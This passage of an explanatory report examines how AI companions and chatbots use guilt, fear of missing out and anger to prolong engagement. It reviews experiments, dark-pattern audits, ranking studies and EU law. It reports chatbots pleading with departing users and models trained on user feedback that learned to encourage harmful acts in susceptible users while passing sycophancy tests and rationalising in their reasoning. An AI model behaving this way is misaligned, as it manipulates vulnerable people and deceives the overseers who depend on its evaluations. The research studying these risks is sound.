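Some of these replies may result more from how a character was written than from company policy. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written to be possessive will probably object when the user leaves. The effect on the user is much the same, but a company that wanted to stop such replies would have to change the characters as well as its own instructions to the model.

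### Do the farewells keep people chatting?

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with US adults to test whether the tactics worked. The abstract lists 3,300 participants, but the samples described in the paper add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then sent a goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. After that they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages from both:

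| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (midpoint 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The widely reported claim that such replies increase engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the second row:

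(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The multiple is large mainly because people who received a friendly farewell sent almost no messages afterwards. With the most effective reply, people sent between three and four more messages and stayed less than a minute and a half longer. The same calculation gives an increase of about six times for words written and five times for time spent.

The guilt appeal was the least effective of the five tactics, with 0.7 extra messages and 26 extra seconds, so the figure of 14 also doesn't apply to guilt. People still sent four times as many messages as after a friendly farewell, but many of these were attempts to leave. In 75% of the 250 conversations the researchers read in which people had written at least once more after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they were going.

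The friendly farewell also ended the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer. If a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell you, you naturally ask what it is, and everyone in that group whose conversation the researchers read showed curiosity. A friend might say the same thing at the door without manipulating anyone. On Klenk's account, it matters whether the chatbot has something to tell you or would have used the line regardless.

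### Which feelings kept people there?

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and amused they had felt when they read the reply. De Freitas and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of a message's effect each feeling accounted for.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on all three measures of engagement. For every tactic, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but not in time spent, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest and leaving. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects.

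Guilt did not explain any of these effects either. The guilt appeal seems to have made people less curious about what the chatbot would say next, which would have led them to leave sooner. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little, because people mostly feel it in close relationships and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

That doesn't rule out a role for guilt. Among participants who wrote again after the guilt appeal, 54% replied courteously, and some participants reassured the chatbot. The mediation analysis didn't include politeness. People can also act to avoid guilt they expect to feel, as noted in Emotion Researcher, so someone who leaves with a kind word may truthfully report feeling none. Participants also gave their ratings after the conversation had ended, when a kind reply could already have relieved any guilt.

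Guilt might affect users more strongly the longer they have known a chatbot. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the researchers compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats and found no difference. But that experiment used only the fear-of-missing-out reply, and ten extra minutes is too little time to form a relationship. Real users can be far more attached. According to Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

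Hiniker and colleagues interviewed people in romantic relationships with chatbots, and one described a companion that would suddenly beg not to be abandoned or forgotten. Sometimes the user comforted it. Other times they pressed the button that replaces a reply with a new one, then felt bad, as though they had erased what it said. They felt guilty even though they knew how the software worked and disliked the pleading. We can't tell from one interview how common this is.

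### What the tactics cost the company

The last column of the table shows why guilt may be a poor choice for an app. People who read the guilt appeal were much more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral reply (70 compared with 46). They were also more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company should be legally liable. Restraint had similar effects. Fear of missing out did not significantly worsen any of these measures, although it was the most effective at keeping people in the chat.

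De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at noticing when a chatbot manipulates them through fear of missing out. The experiment only partly supports him. Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, including the reply that used fear of missing out, but they didn't hold it against the app. Noticing may still offer some protection, because curiosity influences people less when they sense an intention to manipulate them, according to a summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

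The drawbacks are less certain than the gains, because participants read two lines of conversation with an imaginary app, and what they said about quitting may not match what attached users do. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year has more to lose by leaving, and may see a plea to stay as affection.

Anger can also be profitable in ways the experiment didn't measure. Some of the users Hiniker and colleagues interviewed said their companion had accused them of not really loving it. One pointed out that arguments quickly use up the free messages, after which the user has to pay. A burst of angry messages can therefore make money for an app that charges for each message, though it is worth little to an app that wants people to stay for hours.

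### Have newer apps and general assistants done the same?

For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They went through each app from sign-up to cancellation and recorded 276 dark patterns. Many were familiar from shopping sites, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining.

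Others appealed to the user's relationship with the character. Characters expressed attachment almost from the first message, and some apps expressed worry when the user had been away. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked them to explain why. Nomi's character asked the user not to go and said it would miss them. These were single replies, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they show that it also happens to paying customers who want to cancel.

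Dark patterns are harder to identify in companion apps than on shopping sites. In Replika, the companion stands in the background of the subscription page and reacts happily when the user buys something for it. The researchers couldn't always agree on such cases, including whether a character's thanks after a purchase counted as a dark pattern. Thanking someone for a gift is ordinary good manners, but here the character's gratitude rewards the user for paying the company.

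The problem persists in more recent models. *CompanionSafe* (October 2026) tested ten language models as companions in multi-turn conversations. Even those otherwise strong on safety remained vulnerable to risks specific to relationships, including control and manipulation.

General-purpose assistants behave differently. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praise a question, answer it and then offer to do something more. This resembles the fear-of-missing-out tactic more than the guilt appeal, especially when the assistant holds something back. The offer can also be helpful. If the tenant has asked for a letter to the landlord, offering to draft a message to the friend as well may save them time, but repeated offers late at night mostly keep them awake.

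*DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark by Kran and colleagues, tests language models for dark patterns of this kind in their written replies. In their ethics statement, the researchers acknowledge that their choice and definition of the patterns may reflect their own views. Any count of dark patterns may have the same problem, because someone has to decide when a friendly offer becomes pressure. The researchers also warn that someone could use the benchmark to train models to be more manipulative.

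The broadest list comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed hundreds of categories from research on websites, games and other technology, and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging engagement, creating false emotional connection, and pressing people to pay.

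Tactics that use guilt and shame belong to the fourth group, under "Agents Playing on Emotion" and "Confirm-shaming". The report distinguishes between making users feel responsible for a chatbot's pretended distress, which in the terms used here mainly produces guilt, and making them feel bad about themselves, which mainly produces shame. The farewell studies mostly concern guilt, and there is much less evidence on chatbots that shame their users.

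Joshi and colleagues think some of the 37 patterns, such as a companion pretending to have watched a film, are acceptable if users want them and can turn them off. They think companies should avoid others entirely, including playing on users' emotions. The list covers what chatbots could do as well as what they have done, so the inclusion of a pattern isn't evidence that any company uses it.

### One message for everyone, or one chosen for each user

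A confirmshaming button displays a fixed message, while a companion chatbot writes its farewell during the conversation and can mention what the user has just said. The model can do this without predicting that guilt will work on that particular user, and many companion characters may plead with everyone who leaves.

A targeted message would depend on such a prediction. Suppose a companion has learned over several months that the tenant stays whenever it sounds lonely, while another user stays only for gossip. It then pleads with the tenant and hints at a secret to the other user. The app chooses each tactic by estimating what the user will feel, or at least how they will respond.

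Researchers have repeatedly observed untargeted appeals to guilt, but none that were clearly tailored to individual users. De Freitas and colleagues began fresh conversations and said goodbye after four exchanges, so the apps had almost no history from which to work out what would move the user. In the experiments, everyone in a group received the same sentence. The study shows how certain messages affect people on average, but not that any app had modelled a user's feelings.

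The mix of tactics also shows little sign of careful selection. The apps used emotional neglect more often than fear of missing out (79 replies compared with 58), although neglect was much less effective in the experiment and far more likely to put people off. An app that chose its farewells by their measured effect on new users would probably have used fear of missing out more often. The balance of these effects might be different for users who are already attached.

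Joshi and colleagues treat targeting as a risk. One form is adapting emotional appeals to one person, for example by bringing up loneliness the user has mentioned before to keep them talking. Another is picking moments when someone is vulnerable, such as showing an advertisement when their self-esteem is low. They write that there is currently no evidence of companies using this second tactic.

Outsiders would find it hard to show that an app adapts its guilt appeals to each user, because each user sees only their own conversation. Researchers could create two sets of accounts, always giving in to pleading on one and always ignoring it on the other, then send the same goodbye from all of them. If the first set received far more guilt appeals, the app would be adapting to the user in some way. The researchers would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that the model was continuing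 the tone of earlier chats. A company could check more directly by looking at whether its system scores possible replies by their expected effect on each user.

The experiment suggests that, as with the debt collector's reminders, an app would gain most by using guilt appeals only on the people likely to give in. After the guilt appeal, people stayed for 42 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 91 seconds. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, a spread that wide means that most people left quickly and a few stayed much longer.

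## Can a system learn to exploit moral emotions without being told to?

An app could come to plead with exactly those users who give in, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Suppose a company retrains its assistant every week on the replies that users liked. At first, 5% of its replies to people in the tenant's position stoke their anger at the friend. Users give a thumbs-up to 30% of these replies and 20% of the others. If the next version copies the mix of replies that earned a thumbs-up, the share that stokes anger rises to 7.3%. Each further round multiplies the odds by the same ratio:

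odds after n rounds = starting odds × (0.3 / 0.2)ⁿ

After ten rounds, about 75% of the replies provoke anger, though nothing in the procedure mentions anger. Replies that make people feel guilty about leaving, or that relieve their shame, would become more common in the same way if they received more approval. Real training is more complicated, and companies also train models to be accurate and safe, which may limit such replies.

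The procedure doesn't need a model of emotion, but the system must produce some anger-stoking replies before users can reward them. A system that predicts feelings well could find effective replies sooner and make fewer serious mistakes about which users they work on.

Social media feeds work similarly, except that people write the posts and the system only chooses which ones to show. It predicts which posts a user will click on, share or linger over, and puts those near the top. If outrage attracts clicks, the system will show users more of it.

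### Do moral words spread further?

In 2017, a team led by the psychologist William Brady reported on a sample of 563,312 messages about divisive political topics. Each additional moral-emotional word, meaning a word with both moral and emotional content, was associated with about 20% more sharing.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, objected that standard significance tests are poorly suited to such noisy data. To illustrate the problem, they tested for an absurd "XYZ contagion" by counting the letters X, Y and Z in messages. The letters predicted more sharing in four of six datasets, according to an extract in a blog post of the same title by Bownds (2022).

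*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages, following a preregistered plan. This time, each additional word was associated with 15% more sharing. Across all the available studies, the average was 12% (95% confidence interval: 6% to 19%). At that rate, three extra words would be associated with about 40% more sharing (1.12³ ≈ 1.40).

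The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of one dataset. It doesn't establish that moral-emotional words cause the sharing, because people may use more of them when writing about events that would have spread anyway. The effect varies by topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue as the fault of individuals. The effect weakened or even reversed on questions of how institutions govern. That would make sense if the sharing depends on anger, since people need someone to blame in order to feel angry.

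Feedback also changes what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outrage earned likes and shares tended to express more of it later. Experiments that controlled the feedback 240 people received supported the same conclusion. A platform can therefore end up with more outrage to rank even if its software writes none of the posts.

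### What a ranking algorithm adds

A feed full of anger might reflect the accounts a user chose to follow rather than the algorithm's selections. To separate these two influences, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

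The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other side (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about it (−0.17). Yet readers wanted to see these tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own tests, which had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform. So, at least for politics, the algorithm was apparently responding to people's behavior rather than their stated preferences.

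Ranking by what people say they want is only a partial remedy. When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings, anger and hostility fell. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Each re-ranked feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, which may have included few civil ones from political opponents.

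Milli and colleagues compared feeds at one moment, so they couldn't tell whether the anger lasted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds for a week in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*. A language model looked for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. A browser extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) and added more of them to others'. The study had 1,256 participants and took place in the summer before the 2024 US election.

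When the extension moved hostile posts down, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. When it added hostile posts, they felt 2.48 degrees colder. Anger, which participants rated on a similar scale while scrolling, fell by 5.05 points in the first case and rose by 5.13 in the second. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, which suggests the anger soon faded.

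About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a user would struggle to notice a feed making them angrier.

Other results in the same study give some reason to doubt that hostility keeps people scrolling. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder political ones, though political posts in general attracted more than other posts. A feed might therefore fill with hostility partly because its ranking favours political posts, many of which are hostile.

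### Rewarding a chatbot for approval

A chatbot can write something new for each user, so it can treat susceptible users differently. In the earlier example, suppose that 10% of users approve of 60% of the replies that stoke anger, while the other 90% approve of only 10%. The average approval is 15%, below the 20% for other replies, so retraining on all users together would make replies that stoke anger rarer. But if the model can pick out the susceptible 10%, the odds that it stokes their anger triple with each round of retraining (0.6 / 0.2).

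*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would make this distinction. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already safety-trained by its developer. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having earned a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both sets and repeated the process.

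In one set of conversations, users of a therapy chatbot described problems such as gambling, theft or anger. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful thing they wanted to do, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while answering the rest appropriately.

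In one example, a model could earn a reward by relieving a user's guilt. A pharmacist with a gambling habit wanted approval for a plan to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model praised the plan and described taking the medicine as borrowing rather than stealing.

At first, the model received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then replaced these descriptions with an arbitrary difference, that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit it even faster. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. With equal numbers of each, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

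The favourite-colour result is the strongest evidence that a system can exploit an emotion without understanding it. Any detail that correlates with susceptibility is enough, and in a real product that might be the hour at which someone writes or how often they apologise. A model that could recognise shame directly might make fewer errors like the 20%, and such errors matter to a provider if the wrong users react badly.

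Such behaviour can also be hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Its written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the behaviour either, because when the researchers had the model write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

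The simulation by Williams and colleagues is limited evidence about real products. They built the susceptibility into their simulated users, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Their simulated users also rated every reply, whereas most real users rarely rate replies. If only 2% of users are susceptible and few of them give feedback, the signal could be too faint for a model to learn from, or other training could outweigh it. The therapy conversations were only one reply long, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

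Still, some of the conditions clearly exist outside the laboratory. The experiments on sycophantic advice found that people rate replies more highly when those replies approve of their behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite documented cases of companies retraining chatbots on feedback from real users. The simulation therefore gives a company good reason to check for targeting, but it isn't evidence that any particular product does it.

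### Longer conversations and real chat logs

Emotional pressure may take several turns to appear. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn conversations each, with GPT-4o playing the user. Another instance of GPT-4o scored the conversations for 15 manipulation tactics. Blurring the issue and agreeing with the user's mistakes tended to come early, and invented facts and false authority came in the middle. Emotional blackmail (here, threatening bad consequences to make the user give way) and encouraging dependence came mostly towards the end. A test that stopped after one reply would miss much of this.

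CogManip tests how models pursue a hidden goal that someone else has set, so it can't show that they manipulate people without being told to, although the paper describes part of its results as "spontaneous". Every assistant's instructions included a "hidden KPI" (a secret target) and a description of the user's weaknesses. The scoring model also had instructions not to give zeros lightly.

The same problem affects the paper's estimate of which tactics work. Emotional blackmail had the strongest negative correlation with user resistance (−0.81). But the instructions gave the simulated user a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit a weak point, and one model scored both the tactics and the resistance, so part of this correlation was bound to appear.

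When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points out of 10 and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they added pressure to steer the user or prolong the conversation, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well users resisted. An operator who asks only for longer chats could therefore get emotional pressure from one model and not from another.

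Evidence from deployed systems is much thinner. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from people who had bad experiences with chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and the chatbots were more likely to escalate romantic talk once a user had started it. The researchers selected people who had come to harm, so the 70% figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

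Researchers also can't tell from the logs why the chatbots behaved this way. Flattery could come from training on user approval, imitation of human writing, or a company's instructions to play a devoted partner. The cause of the pleading farewells from companion apps is equally unclear. To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare versions of a model from before and after training on user feedback, and usually only the company has both.

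### Do angry customers correct the problem?

Companies could also have a business reason to stop manipulating users. Those who resent it, as people resented the guilt-inducing farewells, may cancel or switch to a competitor.

Whether a company responds depends on what it measures. If a constant share of users cancels each month, then:

lifetime income per user = monthly income ÷ monthly cancellation rate

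Suppose an app earns $10 a month from each user and 5% cancel every month, so the average user brings in $200. Now suppose guilt-inducing farewells raise monthly income to $11 per user and cancellations to 6%. A one-month test would show income up by 10%, but lifetime income per user would fall to about $183. The test might not reveal the extra cancellations. With 1,000 users in each group, 60 would cancel instead of 50, and a gap that large would often arise by chance.

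Targeting could make the tactic profitable again. If the app showed the plea only to people who tend to give in, and kept the extra dollar while cancellations rose only to 5.2%, lifetime income would be about $212. Better predictions of users' feelings would weaken the market pressure against the tactic, because the app would never show the message to the people most likely to leave in anger.

Milli and colleagues had expected market pressure to produce an algorithm that left readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test which rankings bring people back, and that people return to what makes them feel good. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

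*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, the researchers assigned 9,386 desktop users on three platforms to either their usual feed ranking or one of five alternatives meant to benefit society. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and demoted posts containing insults or moral outrage. Others added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

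Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by a small amount (0.027 standard deviations). Their effect on time spent differed by platform:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds less) |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes (12 seconds less) |
| X | +0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds more) |

A company that cared only about how much time users spent on its platform would have a slight reason to keep the existing ranking on Facebook and Reddit, but a slight reason to change it on X. X hadn't already made this change, which suggests that competition doesn't automatically lead a company to a less divisive feed, even when the change would increase use.

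People given the alternative rankings also reported slightly worse experiences overall (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed that ranked outrage lower reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in reported experience, so users don't seem to miss outrage much when they see less of it.

Six months is long enough to make a novelty effect unlikely, since Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But the study measured time on the platform, not whether people eventually closed their accounts. It couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, and it didn't cover chatbots, whose users may be more attached and slower to leave.

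The market is most likely to discourage tactics that people resent, such as guilt trips, and less likely to discourage those they enjoy or don't mind, such as a farewell that hints at a secret. A tenant who is told that the late rent was entirely a friend's fault may feel relieved, rate the assistant highly and come back the next time something goes wrong.

Sometimes a system pressures someone other than the customer. If a landlord hires a debt collector whose chatbot sends guilt-inducing reminders, the tenant can't switch to a kinder collector. The landlord has little commercial reason to object unless the payments stop or good tenants start moving out.

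## Which rules and safeguards apply?

A tenant who can't choose their debt collector depends on the law for protection from the collector's AI system. In the European Union, the main law on such systems is the AI Act of 2024. It bans some kinds of manipulation and emotion recognition, but both bans are narrower than they sound.

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explains when Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably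 likely to.

The Commission reads the part about techniques broadly. The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as when a system learned to manipulate from its training data or because the people rating its replies approved of manipulative ones. It can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist. An open guilt trip, which Susser and colleagues don't count as manipulation, could therefore count under the Act.

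The harm condition excludes most everyday cases. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a guilt-laden farewell kept people chatting about 26 seconds longer than a friendly one, which is too little to count as significant harm. However, under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, harm can accumulate over time. An AI companion that pleads with a user every night might meet the condition if the user is losing sleep and dropping friends, and an authority could plausibly link those losses to the pleading.

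Using shame to sell the tenant a loan comes closer to the ban. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, the prohibited practices include AI dark patterns that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. A small loan on fair terms would probably still be legal, however much shame the assistant used. The recital also says that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising aren't harmful manipulation in themselves.

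Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but this test can miss targeted appeals. If an app shows a plea only to users who tend to give in, the average user may never see it. The European Commission therefore lets authorities consider the effect on a specific person when the manipulation is highly personalised.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely. The recital quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. A tenant three weeks late with the rent may not be in extreme poverty. Loneliness, guilt and shame aren't on the list, although these are the weaknesses that a system predicting moral emotions would be best at finding.

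A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Its guidelines aren't binding, and courts have had little chance to test them. The bans took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the bans.

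The guidelines give companies a reason to test their chatbots. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards before release, and it doesn't treat incidental manipulation as a violation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A company that had checked its chatbot's farewells for manipulation would therefore be in a better position than one that hadn't.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the manipulation bans unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

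The Omnibus changed who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most products whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A national authority will usually oversee a companion app that runs on another company's model, so two apps that send users the same plea could have different regulators.

### Does the ban on inferring emotions cover typed text?

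Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets the ban in line with Article 3, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data comes from technical processing of people's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

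HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferences from facial expressions, voice patterns and keystrokes. In its guidelines, the Commission treats analysis of a text's content as outside the ban. On this reading, an employer may not use software that infers shame from an employee's hesitant typing, but the ban doesn't stop a workplace chatbot from inferring it from the words "I feel like a fraud in every meeting".

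This distinction depends little on how much a system can infer. In the study by Oded and colleagues, models that had only transcripts judged feelings at least as well as students who watched the videos. A court could still interpret the ban more broadly, because the ban itself isn't limited to biometric data and the guidelines don't bind judges. The Omnibus amended other definitions in Article 3 but didn't change this one.

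The Act's transparency rules have the same gap. Under Article 50, anyone using an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. This duty applies if an assistant infers anger from the tenant's voice, but if it infers anger from typed words, it only has to make clear that it is an AI.

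Data protection law offers some protection. A stored note that a named tenant "feels ashamed about money" is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether it came from speech or text. The company needs a legal basis for keeping it, and the tenant can ask to see it and have it corrected. These rights are less useful if the tenant doesn't know the note exists.

### Consumer law and companion laws

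The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may matter more than the AI Act for the pleading farewell. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. Staying in a chat could qualify by the same reasoning, though a regulator would still have to show that the plea was unfair rather than just sentimental.

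The directive also bans one guilt appeal in all circumstances. A trader may not tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that says it will be deleted unless the user subscribes makes a very similar appeal, but it has no job to lose, so a court might not apply the ban to it.

The table shows how other laws apply to a companion that makes an adult user feel guilty for leaving:

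| Law | Main provision | Does it reach the farewell? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms may not use interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice | Probably not. It covers services that spread users' content to the public, and excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive or the GDPR |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation | Not yet. The Commission scheduled a proposal for late 2026, and it would bind nobody until Parliament and Council adopted it |
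| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled, have a protocol for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take breaks | No |
| New York, companion law (in force since November 2025) | Companions must try to detect suicidal thoughts, and remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't human | No |

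An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement, which could have covered a chatbot's plea for the user to stay. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

China has gone further than California or New York. Ifländer and colleagues describe interim measures for human-like AI services that require "emotional boundaries" and the prevention of "overdependence". These measures could plausibly apply to an AI companion that regularly pleads with its users, though much depends on how officials define overdependence.

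One reason for these gaps is that lawyers and designers mean different things by "dark pattern". Joshi and colleagues point out that the legal concept focuses on practices that get people to hand over something of value, such as money or data. Design researchers also include practices that cause gradual psychological harm. If an AI companion makes a user feel guilty but this only prolongs the chat by half a minute, the practice is easier to criticise as bad design than to prosecute.

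### What the laboratories have promised

Companies' own rules sometimes go further than the law. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation. It also tells the assistant to avoid sycophancy and to support users' ties to other people, even when users regard the assistant as a companion. A reply that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye would go against both the ban on steering and the aim of supporting their other relationships.

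Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may appeal to people's emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. This resembles the philosophical idea that an emotion should fit the facts. Claude could remind the tenant that the landlord has heard nothing for three weeks, but could not make the tenant feel worthless. Businesses that build products on Claude also can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions. That would rule out a companion that pretends to suffer when a lonely user leaves.

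Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds at which the company should add protections. Since September 2025, one threshold has covered models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm on a severe scale. This is meant for something more like a model that could swing an election, so a chatbot that pleads with one user not to leave, or shames one tenant while pitching a loan, falls far below the threshold.

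These commitments are voluntary, and they don't establish how the models behave. They also don't bind other companies, such as an app developer that writes a possessive character for a freely available model.

### Reminders, stored feelings and goodbyes

Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosures that tell users they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that this approach is based on a misunderstanding of how people use chatbots, because very few users think they are talking to a person. Knowing they are talking to a machine doesn't stop them from responding socially. The experiments on sycophantic advice support this view, since labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly change its influence on people's judgment.

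Disclosing a conflict of interest is more informative, but it can backfire. Earlier research on human advisers found that people who learn of a conflict sometimes still give biased advice too much weight, or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. The tenant might therefore still take the loan after learning that the assistant earns a commission on it. The commission is still worth disclosing, because the tenant can't compare offers sensibly without knowing about it.

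The Center for Democracy and Technology's report on dark patterns, by Luria, Joshi and colleagues, recommends giving users more control. Companies should collect only the data they need, make personalisation opt-in, and let users review and delete what the system has stored. They should also show people how much time they spend with a chatbot, and offer a version without its social and emotional features, possibly as the default.

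Limits on storing personal information would protect privacy, since a record of what makes a person ashamed could leak or reach an advertiser. They would probably do less to prevent manipulation within a conversation, because a model can infer a good deal from the current chat, and personal information added less than half a point to persuasion in a large British experiment. Limits would do more against tactics that depend on history. An app that deletes its records after each conversation can't learn over several months that a particular user always stays when the app sounds lonely.

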